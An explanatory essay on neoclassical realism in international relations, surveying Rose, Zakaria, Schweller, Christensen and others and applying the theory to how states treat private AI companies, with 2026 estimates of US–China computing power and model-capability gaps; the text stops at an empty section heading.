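# Neoclassical realism and national AI strategies: why states under similar pressure treat private AI differently

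## What is neoclassical realism, and what was it built to explain?

Neoclassical realism is a theory of foreign policy. Its proponents argue that a state's power relative to other states sets the pressures and opportunities it faces, and that conditions inside the state shape how it responds. Those conditions include what leaders perceive, how much money, labour and compliance a government can obtain from its society, and how far government, firms and public agree. Gideon Rose coined the name in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), a review article on five recent books. Scholars have since used the theory to study alliances, military interventions and grand strategy, meaning a state's long-range plan for using all its resources to pursue its international goals.

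Competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case for the theory. Governments facing much the same contest treat the companies at its centre very differently. Beijing directs AI companies that it mostly does not own. Washington began in 2026 to discuss taking government stakes in American ones. Governments without a leading AI company have to decide how far to depend on foreign ones. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over the AI they rely on, notes that national strategies assign roles to firms and public authorities, and that relations between states and markets vary substantially. A student of domestic politics would expect this variation, but it is harder to explain for anyone who thinks that international competition makes states behave alike.

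A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, trains models at or near the most capable level of the time. Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and "computing power" refers to the amount of calculation those chips can perform. It serves as a rough measure of national strength in AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition, even assumes that a country's total computing capability determines its national power in the field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work, although definitions vary. Private companies may own much of the computing power on a country's territory and employ most of the people who know how to use it, so a country can be strong in AI while its government directly controls little of that strength.

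### Structural realism and its limit

Neoclassical realists build on structural realism, or neorealism, whose standard version is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz started from anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements, so each state must provide for its own survival. He also treated states as "like units" that perform the same functions and differ mainly in their relative power. Ideology and form of government are then irrelevant to explaining international outcomes, as Kitchen (2010) notes in *Systemic pressures and domestic ideas*.

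Waltz expected states in this position to balance against the power of others, either internally, by arming and mobilising their own resources, or externally, by finding allies. He also expected them to emulate one another, since a state that ignores a rival's successful army, administration or technology falls behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. In a system without a central authority, states guard their relative power, and they may race to develop AI because it could automate labour and help one military dominate another. We can expect a race from this reasoning, but we can't infer whether a government will buy from the companies developing AI, subsidise them or take them over.

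Waltz acknowledged this limit. He wrote that a theory of international politics can identify the pressures on states but not "just how, and how effectively, the units of a system will respond". It explains recurring outcomes, such as the formation of balances of power, over long periods and on average, but not, as he put it, "why state X made a certain move last Tuesday". According to Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking neoclassical realism at theory's end*, neoclassical realism was developed to explain such moves.

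Structural realism may leave less to explain than its critics suppose. In a 2018 exchange of letters by Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues in *International Security*, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent reported that between 1816 and 1990 great powers responded routinely and promptly to rivals' military build-ups and innovations about 80 per cent of the time. They found only six clear cases of external balancing, five of them in wartime. If the count is right, a great power will seldom ignore a rival's lead in an important military technology. But the count concerns whether states armed and imitated, and two states can both respond promptly while drawing on their societies in quite different ways.

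Emulation also leaves room for states to differ. Waltz himself did not expect competitors to become identical, and Linde Desmaele, in the forum by Meibauer and colleagues, offers a reason. States add borrowed practices to institutions they already have, and the staff of those institutions have an interest in preserving them. A national security office, for example, can outlive its purpose because its staff want to keep their jobs. Two governments can thus copy the same foreign success and end up with different arrangements. Desmaele therefore calls emulation "path-dependent".

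### Rose's four approaches

Waltz doubted that a true theory of foreign policy was possible. He argued that because both internal and external causes drive foreign policy, scholars should settle for analyses that include whatever seems relevant to a case. Rose thought they could do better, and compared four general approaches.

The most common approach to explaining foreign policy looks to domestic politics, and scholars often call it by the German term, *Innenpolitik*. Its adherents attribute a state's conduct to its ideology, party politics, national character or economic structure. A familiar example is the claim that democracies behave differently from other states. Rose objected that states with similar domestic systems often act differently abroad, while dissimilar states in similar situations often act alike.

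Offensive realists, among them John Mearsheimer, reverse the logic. They argue that security is scarce and that states seek it by maximising their advantage over others. On this view, international pressure is strong and clear enough to make similarly placed states behave alike, whatever their internal character. The objection is also reversed, because similarly placed states do not always act alike. Differences in how governments treat AI companies are an anomaly for this theory to the extent that those governments really are similarly placed.

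Defensive realists think security is often plentiful, so normal states can relax and respond to the occasional threat by balancing against it in good time. In their view, conflict arises chiefly when military technology favours the attacker. When states behave aggressively without that cause, defensive realists turn to domestic explanations. Rose objected that they explain too much with domestic factors brought in as the need arises, and that their emphasis on threat overlooks how a state's own power affects what it finds threatening. Rose cited Melvyn Leffler's history of the Truman administration, in which American worries about the Soviet Union came partly from America's increased strength.

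Rose used the term "neoclassical realism" for a fourth approach, which he found in the five books he was reviewing. One was an anthology of journal articles, *The Perils of Anarchy*. The others were Fareed Zakaria's book on the United States in the late nineteenth century, William Wohlforth's on the Soviet Union in the Cold War, Thomas Christensen's on the United States and China between 1947 and 1958, and Randall Schweller's on the main states of the Second World War. Each author started with the distribution of power and found that it did not translate directly into policy. The table simplifies Rose's comparison.

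| Approach | The international system | States | Route to foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-politics theories | Unimportant | Differ greatly | Internal factors → policy |
| Offensive realism | Very important; security is scarce | Alike for this purpose | International pressure → policy |
| Defensive realism | Important at times | Differ greatly | International pressure *or* internal factors → policy |
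| Neoclassical realism | Important, but hard to read | Differ | International pressure → internal factors → policy |

The theories in the last two rows use the same two kinds of cause differently. A defensive realist can use either kind, depending on the case, while a neoclassical realist has to place both in a single sequence and show how one acts through the other.

### From relative power to policy

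The sequence begins with relative material power, which Rose called the independent variable. He followed Wohlforth in defining power as resources. A scholar who defined it as influence over others would have to infer it from the same outcomes it was meant to explain. Resources can be assessed beforehand, at least roughly, and for AI the obvious candidates are chips, electricity, engineers and money.

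Pressure from the international system then passes through intervening variables, or domestic filters, to shape foreign policy, which the theory tries to explain. Rose's article dealt mainly with two filters. First, leaders act on their perceptions of power, which may be outdated or wrong. Second, leaders control only part of their country's resources, so a rich country with a weak government may act like a poorer one. Later authors have added public opinion, regime type, culture and strategic ideas. *The Nexus of Power, Culture, and Elite Interactions* (2025) proposes adding dealings among rival elites.

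Rose argued that the international system limits the menu of choices that leaders consider without forcing any one choice on them. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, editors of *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy* (2009), illustrate this with American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that any president would have used force to topple the Taliban and destroy Al Qaeda's havens in Afghanistan. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the campaign to spread democracy in the Middle East also had domestic sources: the presidency's dominance in security policy, the efforts of neoconservatives in and around the administration, and a long American tradition of liberal ideals. In their account, external threat and American power made a military response likely, and domestic factors determined its character and much of its location. This argument depends on a judgement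 about what other presidents would have done, and much neoclassical realist work depends on similar judgements. Rose therefore recommended historical narrative with explicit counterfactuals, and conceded that the theory's looseness makes it harder to falsify.

The theory is realist because it treats power as the primary explanation. Its adherents hold that no state escapes the limits of its international position in the long run, and that domestic factors are, as Kitchen puts it, "analytically subordinate". Rose therefore predicted that a state's ambitions abroad will eventually grow or shrink with its relative power. Domestic factors affect when and how this happens. Change may come suddenly, when a crisis alters leaders' perceptions, and a state with a weak government will take longer to turn new wealth into influence.

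Neoclassical realism is "neoclassical" because it again looks inside the state, which Waltz had treated as a unit for the sake of his theory. Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau had written at length about statesmen, national morale and the quality of government, but they shared no common method, and their assumptions and aims differed so widely that Rose avoided the plain label "classical". Neoclassical realists wanted to put such insights into an explicit theory and test it against competing theories. They also differed from constructivists, who argue that the consequences of anarchy depend on the meanings states give it. Neoclassical realists hold that there is a real distribution of power, and that a government that misjudges it will eventually be harmed by the mistake.

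Taliaferro and colleagues describe an imperfect "transmission belt" between the international system and policy. States have considerable latitude in defining their security interests in the short run, but leaders who consistently ignore international pressure over the long run risk their state's survival. The contest over frontier AI is only a few years old, so any differences between governments so far fall in the short run, when, according to the theory, domestic factors have the most influence.

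### How clear and how pressing the situation is

Rose described anarchy as "murky", rather than harsh or benign, and wrote that states grope their way through it. That leaves open how murky a given situation is. Norrin Ripsman, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Steven Lobell took up the point in their 2016 book *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics*. Messmer notes in a review that they presented the book as an answer to the shortcomings critics had alleged since 1998. It includes two ideas that help grade the pressure on a state.

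System clarity is how well a state can tell from its international situation what the threat is, how soon it will arrive and how best to respond. Clarity is high when a hostile army is massing on the border. It was much lower for the United States in 1945, after winning the Second World War, and in 1990, after winning the Cold War, because officials had to assess dangers that were new to them. With two superpowers left in 1945, some rivalry was likely, but the distribution of power did not determine whether the United States would contain the Soviet Union or agree with it to divide Europe into spheres of influence.

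A strategic environment is restrictive when a serious threat is near and few good responses exist. It is permissive when threats are distant or mild and leaders can choose among several acceptable courses. A large opportunity that will soon close also narrows the choice. Restrictiveness is distinct from clarity. For example, leaders may see a danger plainly and know that it is decades away, or they may be sure that something dangerous is close without knowing how to respond.

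The environment a state faces also depends on more than the distribution of power. Foulon's (2019) thesis on American strategy towards China from 2011 to 2015 treats the two as separate independent variables and finds that the environment was less permissive in those years. A rival's technical breakthrough or a sudden crisis can narrow a state's options even when the overall balance of resources hardly changes.

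The distinction between permissive and restrictive environments affects which goals leaders can pursue. In the exchange by Fiammenghi and colleagues, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman write that leaders put the state's physical survival and political autonomy first, its power position next, and its ideological, religious, social and economic aims last. A permissive environment lets leaders pursue the lower goals, so governments with different values and institutions have room to diverge, while a restrictive one returns their focus to survival. They also point out that Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which have little in common politically, all joined the American "war on terror" after September 2001. But France, which had sent forces to Afghanistan, opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the threat was far more open to dispute.

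Domestic filters should therefore matter most when the environment is permissive or the signals are unclear, and least when a near and obvious threat leaves one sensible response. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman allow an exception to the priority of survival. Leaders about to lose office may temporarily sacrifice some national security to stay in power if they believe the damage will not be too great.

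## How do leaders' perceptions, state capacity and society change a country's response to outside pressure?

Scholars have concentrated on three domestic factors, each of which can stop outside pressure from changing policy. Leaders may not notice that the balance of power has changed. They may notice but lack the money, people or administrative capacity to respond. Or they may have these resources but fail to persuade the public or their own colleagues to accept the sacrifices involved.

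### Perceptions of power

To explain a state's conduct by its relative power alone, one must assume that its officials judge that power fairly accurately. Aaron Friedberg examined this assumption in *The Weary Titan* (1988), a study of Britain between 1895 and 1905 that Rose counts among the forerunners of neoclassical realism. Britain was losing economic and military ground to its rivals. Different departments looked at different parts of the problem, and their debates centered on simple numerical indicators, which officials often relied on because they were familiar rather than because they measured the right thing. Views changed slowly as new ideas spread, though occasional crises sped up the process. The resulting policies were halting and inconsistent. Some ignored serious weaknesses, and others solved one problem but created another that was possibly worse.

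William Wohlforth explained the whole course of the Cold War in this way in *The Elusive Balance* (1993). The Second World War had removed Germany and Japan as great powers, but it left no clear ranking among the victors. Soviet leaders kept pressing for the influence and prestige that they thought their country's strength had earned. American leaders, who considered their own power larger and more varied, kept refusing. In Wohlforth's account, the periods of tension from the 1940s to the 1980s all followed much the same course:

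1. Both governments acknowledge that power has shifted, but they interpret the shift differently.
2. Moscow makes a new bid for prestige, and the early results encourage it.
3. Sharp crises reveal how far apart the two interpretations are.
4. Neither side will go to war to settle the question, so both accept a stalemate, and tension eases until they perceive another shift.

Officials misjudge power partly because only war really tests it. In peacetime they have to compare unlike things, such as armies, economies and alliances, whose usefulness changes with circumstances. States also differ in how well they turn resources into influence, and a country's prestige can differ from its military strength for a long time. Linde Desmaele, in the forum by Meibauer and colleagues, adds that policymakers can't absorb all the information they receive, so they fit new events into beliefs formed from earlier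 experience. They can therefore have good evidence of a threat and still not recognise it.

Leaders' beliefs about national power tend to change late, and often suddenly. Fareed Zakaria found that American statesmen in the late nineteenth century revised their views abruptly, in response to wars and other crises more than to statistics. Thomas Christensen found a similar shock in 1947. Britain had been weakening for years, but only when the extent of its decline suddenly became plain did the Truman administration recognise how power was distributed and turn to active containment of the Soviet Union. Shocks do not always have this effect. The British officials Friedberg studied lived through several crises, none of which decisively changed their minds.

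Leaders can also be wrong about who is strong. In August 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead of joining France and Britain against Germany. Randall Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) traces the decision to Stalin miscounting Europe's great powers. Stalin thought France and Britain together formed a third pole, roughly a match for Germany, and expected a long war in the west that would exhaust both sides and leave the Soviet Union free to expand. In Schweller's view there were only two poles, Germany and the Soviet Union, and Stalin would have done far better to threaten Hitler with a war on two fronts. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Few observers in 1939 expected that, so Stalin's mistake is much easier to see in hindsight.

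Misjudgements can also change the distribution of power. According to Wohlforth, the last cycle of Cold War tension was easing by 1985 and would probably have ended in another truce, on roughly the terms of 1970. But Mikhail Gorbachev had read internal assessments that Soviet capabilities had badly deteriorated, and believed that the right reforms could restore them. The full extent of the weakness became clear only during the reforms, too late for the Soviet leadership to save its empire or the state.

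Wohlforth concedes that, although perceptions broadly followed real capabilities, no one could have predicted the precise pattern in advance from any single indicator or index. This limits what leaders' perceptions can explain. A scholar who infers leaders' beliefs from their policy can attribute any surprising policy to misperception, so the evidence about beliefs has to come from elsewhere, such as the internal assessments that Gorbachev received.

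### Extractive capacity

Leaders who read the situation correctly still cannot use all their country's resources. This is the central argument of Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998), a study of American foreign policy after the Civil War. Historians had usually asked why the United States expanded abroad in the decades before the First World War, but Zakaria found it more puzzling that a country that had become perhaps the richest in the world did not expand sooner and further.

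Zakaria's answer depends on a distinction between national power, which is the whole of a country's resources, and state power, which is the portion its government can extract for its own purposes. State power also reflects how easily central decision-makers can get their way. He argues that state power is what matters for foreign policy, because governments make that policy.

After the Civil War ended in 1865, American industry grew quickly, but the federal government remained small and divided. Presidents and their secretaries of state repeatedly tried to turn the country's new wealth into influence abroad, but could not get the men or money from state governments or society. A review published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation, adds that Congress had more power than the executive branch and that state and local governments collected much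 more revenue than the national one. Zakaria considered 22 chances to expand from 1865 to 1889, and the United States passed up many of them. In 1870, for example, the Senate refused to ratify President Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic.

The US federal government became stronger in the 1880s and 1890s, mainly to deal with the domestic strains of industrialisation. By the mid-1890s the executive could bypass Congress or push it into supporting expansion. Victory over Spain in 1898 made American leaders more aware of their country's strength, and the United States expanded greatly in the following years.

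Zakaria also tested the defensive realist prediction that states become more active abroad when powerful and aggressive rivals threaten them. He found mostly the opposite. The United States usually pulled back when it faced real threats and became more active as it grew more secure.

The federal government grew for domestic reasons, not simply because of foreign pressure, which strengthens the argument. But wealth, administrative capacity and leaders' confidence all rose in the 1890s, and the history of one country cannot easily show how much each contributed. *A theory of growing concerns* (1998), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, suggested that sceptics might doubt whether the American story proves the theory.

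In a later case, one government's capacity changed more abruptly. *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing* (Borges, Smith and Eslami, 2025) summarises Elias Götz's study of Russian policy towards the Baltic states since 1995. Götz defines state capacity as extraction (raising taxes and mobilising resources) and autonomy (making and carrying out decisions against the wishes of powerful interest groups). Russia had little of either between 1995 and 2003. Tax collection was in disarray, capital was leaving the country, business tycoons helped to shape policy, and Moscow was struggling to control its regions, above all Chechnya. In Götz's view, this is why Russia could not respond to NATO's expansion into the Baltic.

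By 2004 Vladimir Putin's government had introduced a new tax code, ended tax concessions to the regions and reorganised the tax service. Tax revenue rose from 9.2 per cent of national income in 1998 to 24.5 per cent in 2006. Russia then gave money and support to friendly groups in the Baltic states, backed Russian-language schools and media there, repeatedly violated Baltic airspace and, in Götz's account, carried out cyberattacks, including one on Estonia in 2007. It did not use force because doing so risked a war with NATO, so relative power still limited its policy. But world oil prices also rose steeply in those years and would have raised Russia's revenue even without the reforms.

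### Emulating, innovating or keeping old methods

Zakaria's distinction helps explain how much a government can do abroad, while Jeffrey Taliaferro wanted to explain which kind of response it chooses. Structural realists expect states under threat to copy the methods of the most successful powers, but Taliaferro observed in *State building for future wars* (2006) that states do not always do so promptly or in the same way. A state can emulate the leading powers, try to counter them through innovation, or continue with its existing strategy.

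In Taliaferro's model, a state's incentive to change comes from its external vulnerability, which depends on its relative power, its geography and whether military technology favours attackers or defenders. State power determines whether the government can act on that incentive. The government can obtain resources from society by coercion, through taxation, requisition and expropriation, or by agreement. Its success depends on institutions, nationalism and ideology. A population that identifies strongly with the state, or expects it to direct the economy, will tolerate heavier demands.

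The two conditions together yield four expectations.

| | High state power | Low state power |
|---|---|---|
| **High external vulnerability** | The state emulates the leading powers | The state keeps its old methods, at least in the short run |
| **Low external vulnerability** | The state has room to innovate | The state has little reason or ability to change |

Emulation, or copying a rival's methods, suits a capable state in danger because the rival has already shown that they work. Innovation takes time and spare resources and may fail, so it suits a capable state that feels fairly safe. A weak state in danger needs change the most but is the least able to carry it out.

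Taliaferro's chapter *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, in the 2009 volume he edited with Lobell and Ripsman, illustrates the model with six great powers over three centuries: China, France, Great Britain, Japan, Prussia (later Germany) and the United States. It begins with the sharpest contrast, between China and Japan, which faced the same threat from Western imperial powers in the mid-nineteenth century. China's Qing dynasty also faced rebellions at home and could not mobilise the resources to defend the empire. Britain defeated it in the first Opium War, and Britain and France together in the second. Provincial leaders then tried to reform the army, build an arms industry and strengthen traditional Confucian government, an effort known as the Tongzhi Restoration (1862 to 1874). These and later reforms prolonged the dynasty until 1911 but did not stop China's relative decline.

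Japan's rulers heard of China's defeat from Dutch and Chinese ships calling at Nagasaki. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay and ended two centuries of self-imposed isolation. The Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's feudal government, could not defend the country either, and in 1867–68 samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Choshu overthrew it in the name of Emperor Meiji. The new leaders spent the next twenty years methodically copying the military, political and technological practices of the European powers.

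Japan began with a weak government. Outside pressure helped to bring it down, and its successors built a stronger state. Over a few decades, then, outside pressure can partly create the state capacity that is supposed to shape the effects of that pressure. Japan could also learn from China's defeat, which makes the two countries harder to compare than they first seem.

Desmaele argues that because emulation is path-dependent, a mixture of old and new practices sometimes works better than the original, and a once weak state can become stronger than its models. Path dependence can also hold back powerful states, which may stop learning from others because past success has convinced them of their superiority. This rigidity can contribute to their decline. Still, Desmaele argues that in the long run states do copy successful innovations, as Waltz expected.

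A government may also leave its capacity unused for years. Borges and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Zakaria's, Taliaferro's and Götz's, for implying that capacity turns directly into military strength. They argue that something has to convince leaders that the armed forces are inadequate, and illustrate this with Russia. The government had more revenue by the mid-2000s but began serious military reform only after the war with Georgia in 2008. Russia won, but the fighting persuaded its leaders that their forces needed modernising. They then tried out new weapons in smaller conflicts before invading Ukraine in 2022. Borges and colleagues describe the study as a plausibility probe, meaning that it illustrates a theory without testing it. It does suggest that a government needs both the revenue and leaders who see a reason to spend it on the army.

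### Winning support for a costly strategy

Leaders need money and soldiers from people who may not want to provide them. Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* (1996) examines how leaders dealt with this problem in American and Chinese policy between 1947 and 1958. Scholars agreed that Washington and Beijing cooperated from 1972 to balance against the Soviet Union, but they mostly explained the earlier hostility by ideology, domestic politics or the psychology of leaders. Christensen argued that the hostility, too, began with changes in the international balance of power, and that domestic politics then shaped it.

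The filter in this account is national political power, which Christensen defines as leaders' ability to mobilise their nation's people and resources behind security policy. Christensen argues that when leaders see a shift in the balance of power, they choose a long-term strategy that demands peacetime sacrifices, which the public resists because it sees no immediate danger. The leaders therefore start, prolong or exaggerate a conflict in a secondary arena that the public finds easier to understand. The conflict makes the country seem to be in danger, which allows leaders to win support for the long-term strategy.

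In 1947 the Truman administration wanted to contain the Soviet Union and rebuild Western Europe, but Congress and the public had just paid for a world war. Truman presented the policy as a worldwide defence of free peoples against communism. That made it hard to abandon the Nationalists in China's civil war, so the administration kept helping them even though its officials saw little strategic benefit. In 1958 Mao was launching the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly through mass labour. That summer Chinese forces began shelling Quemoy, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the resulting crisis helped Mao justify the effort he demanded of the population.

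Rose observes that Christensen's leaders come across as far-sighted and their publics as reluctant to make sacrifices except to counter an obvious military threat. Mao does not fit this picture well. The Great Leap led to a famine that killed tens of millions, so the public had good reason for the reluctance he overcame.

Some historians, including Richard Freeland, had already argued, similarly, that the Truman administration promoted anti-communism at home to win support for its foreign policy. Christensen gave economic motives less weight and argued that the administration used existing anti-communist feeling and stayed in control of it. Settling the disagreement depends largely on private records. If leaders privately thought the secondary conflict undesirable, as Christensen maintains, they were using it, but if they believed what they told the public, ideology explains their policy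 more simply.

Tudor Onea, in the forum by Meibauer and colleagues, generalises the sequence into two steps. Leaders first survey the international situation, including how allies and rivals are likely to react, and choose a strategy without considering how to win domestic support for it. They then win over voters, officials and the armed forces through persuasion, side payments, coercion and compromise. The compromises may affect the strategy's timing, scale or wording. Onea contrasts this with liberal theories, in which powerful domestic groups first decide what the state wants and the government then pursues it abroad. The two steps may be hard to separate in practice, because experienced politicians can anticipate which strategies would fail to win support and never propose them.

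### Why states underbalance

The leaders Christensen studied generally got their strategy in the end, though with drawbacks, while Schweller studied states that failed to act. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) used "underbalancing" for cases in which states fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react or respond feebly. His 2006 book of the same title gives a stricter definition. As quoted in Stangler's review, the aggressor must be "dangerous and unappeasable", and the state's own efforts must be essential to deter or defeat it. This excludes a state that can safely leave others to balance against the aggressor. It also separates underbalancing from overbalancing, in which a state arms against a country that poses no threat.

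Schweller traces underbalancing to four domestic conditions. The first two mainly affect whether leaders are willing to act.

- **Elite consensus** is agreement among leaders about whether a threat exists and how serious it is. Without it, those who want to arm must first win an argument with colleagues who see a different danger or none.
- **Elite cohesion** is the absence of lasting divisions within the political leadership. Leaders can agree about a threat and still be unable to act together, because rival factions will not let one another take the credit or the offices that come with rearmament.

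The other two mainly affect whether the state can obtain what it needs.

- **Social cohesion** is how far a population is politically and socially integrated. Members of a fragmented society may distrust one another more than they fear a foreign power, and they resist sacrifices that would benefit their domestic opponents.
- **Regime or government vulnerability** is the risk that those in power will fall. A weak government lacks the legitimacy to demand taxes and military service, and it may fear that demanding them will bring it down.

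These conditions can combine in several ways. The publisher's account of Schweller's book mentions five causal schemes that lead to underbalancing. Schweller tested them on Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the War of the Triple Alliance of 1864 to 1870, in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. France in the 1930s met most of the conditions. Its governments seldom lasted a year, left and right were bitterly divided, and some on the right feared the French left more than they feared Hitler.

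Schweller concludes that incoherent, fragmented states are the most likely to underbalance, especially when domestic politics constrains their leaders. This challenges structural realists, who predict that states facing dangerous threats will act as coherent units and arm or find allies. But the definition of underbalancing relies partly on hindsight. Leaders in the 1930s disagreed about whether Germany could be appeased, and a government that declines to arm against a rival that turns out to be harmless is not counted as underbalancing.

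Scholars also disagree about how often states underbalance. In the exchange by Fiammenghi and colleagues, Rosato and Parent count great powers' responses to rivals and conclude that neoclassical realists can explain only the few cases in which a great power failed to respond promptly. However, their count covers only great powers, and even rare failures can matter a great deal if they occur in the years before a major war.

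### The 2016 synthesis

By the early 2010s neoclassical realists had many more filters to choose from. Schweller, for example, had proposed adding states' goals in *Deadly Imbalances*, where he sorted the powers of the Second World War by strength and by how dissatisfied they were. He called Nazi Germany a "wolf", the Soviet Union a "fox", Italy and Japan "jackals" and the United States an "ostrich". Rose found the idea useful but objected that Schweller never settled where dissatisfaction comes from. It may arise inside a state, or it may arise because a rising power has not yet received the influence that its new strength would justify, in which case the filter is not domestic. Kitchen noted in 2010 that the choice of filters had varied with the historical case, and *Neoclassical Realism and the Domestic Level*, a later critical review, calls their introduction unsystematic.

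In their 2016 book, Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell grouped the filters on this list into four clusters. The examples in the table come from the studies above and from Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman's account of the Iraq war.

| Cluster | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leader images | The beliefs of the few people who decide foreign policy about their own state, its rivals and the world | Stalin's belief in 1939 that France and Britain could hold off Germany |
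| Strategic culture | Assumptions about security and the use of force that leaders, officials and the public share | American liberal ideals before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 |
| State-society relations | How far government and social groups agree, and how well each can resist the other | Truman's difficulty in winning support for containment |
| Domestic institutions | The formal rules and bodies that decide who takes part in policy and who can block it | The Senate's power to reject Grant's treaty in 1870 |

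Extractive capacity falls under more than one cluster. The federal government's weakness in Zakaria's study was institutional, while a population's willingness to pay taxes or serve belongs to state-society relations. Schweller's four causes also fall into different clusters, since disagreement about a threat belongs to leader images and a divided public to state-society relations.

According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the book is meant to explain short-term behaviour in crises, foreign policy, changes in grand strategy, and long-term patterns in international politics. The importance of each cluster of factors depends on the time available, because time determines who can take part in a decision.

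In a crisis lasting days or weeks, a few people make the decisions, often in secret. They have no time to raise taxes, pass a law or negotiate with interest groups, so they must use the forces they already have. Leader images should therefore matter most. Strategic culture matters too, because people under pressure rely on assumptions they rarely question.

Over months or a few years, a policy needs budgets, legislation and cooperation. Legislatures can amend it, interest groups can lobby against it and officials can carry it out slowly or badly. State-society relations and domestic institutions therefore matter more, and leaders' personal beliefs matter less. Christensen's account of 1947 is mainly about this stage, because Truman had to get Congress to fund containment.

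Strategic culture, institutions and the relationship between state and society outlast individual leaders and shape grand strategy over decades. But they can also change, as Meiji Japan shows, and international pressure may cause the change. Factors that stay fixed during a crisis may therefore need explaining in a study that covers a generation. *The Nexus of Power, Culture, and Elite Interactions* similarly criticizes neoclassical realists for often treating ideas as static, although dealings among elites keep altering them.

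Over any of these periods, a near and obvious danger reduces the influence of all four clusters. Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell thus offer a way to choose in advance which cluster to examine. Earlier authors mostly made that choice case by case.

They also divide the research into three types, according to what it tries to explain. In Type I work, scholars explain exceptions to what structural realists would expect. Schweller, whose study of underbalancing is an example, has called this a "theory of mistakes". Borges and colleagues place their own study of Russia in this type. In Type II work, scholars try to explain foreign policy in general, including choices between several reasonable options, which the international situation alone cannot explain. Messmer notes that Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell thought existing work had not moved beyond these two types.

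Type III is their proposal for a theory of international politics. Kitchen sets out its logic in the forum by Meibauer and colleagues. When a state comes under international pressure, the four clusters affect how its leaders perceive the pressure, choose a response and carry it out. Other states go through the same process. The states' policies interact to produce an international outcome, such as a stable balance of power or a major war, which becomes the pressure that every state faces next. Domestic politics therefore helps cause international conditions as well as shaping how states respond to them.

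In 2009 the three approvingly quoted Waltz's view that nobody can understand international politics by adding up the foreign policies of states, but by 2016 they considered his distinction between international politics and foreign policy largely overdrawn. Kitchen thinks the change is worthwhile but finds the book's idea of an international outcome too narrow, because it concentrates on the balance of power and major wars. He would also include outcomes such as whether the world economy is open or divided into closed blocs. Onea accepts the aim of explaining international outcomes but rejects the premise that domestic groups can capture grand strategy. In his version, leaders choose the strategy independently, and society affects only how they carry it out.

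## How strong and how clear is the pressure that AI puts on governments?

The pressure that AI puts on a government depends first on which countries have the chips, the best models and the money. The strength of that pressure is how much the state would lose by falling behind. Strong pressure can still be unclear, because a government may be sure that the stakes are enormous without knowing when the loss would come or how to prevent it.

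### Who has the chips

The United States holds most of the world's AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent, roughly.

China's share is the hardest to measure. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smugglers may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausibly between 290,000 and 1.6 million), which would be about a third of China's total. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in foreign data centres, generally legally, but Epoch AI does not include this in its smuggling estimate. Staff at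 the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as a lower bound because little information about its computing infrastructure is public.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a country that kept buying the same amount of computing power each quarter would see its share of new capacity halve in that time.

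### How far apart the best models are

The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models. Analysts usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own set. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures the hacking ability of models that anyone can download and run.

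On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the race overnight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) placed the model on two indexes and got very different results.

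| Test | Chinese model | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | Successive leading models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| US government tests, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Hacking tests, 2026 (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
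| Epoch's index, July 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The last two rows differ because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's index gives more weight to how hard each test is. Kimi K3 also did worse on some of the skills that matter most to security agencies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

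Newer reports differ on whether China is catching up with the US in AI. In October, the Chinese state media outlet China Daily put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Percentages and months are hard to compare, since a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain.

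### Who has the money

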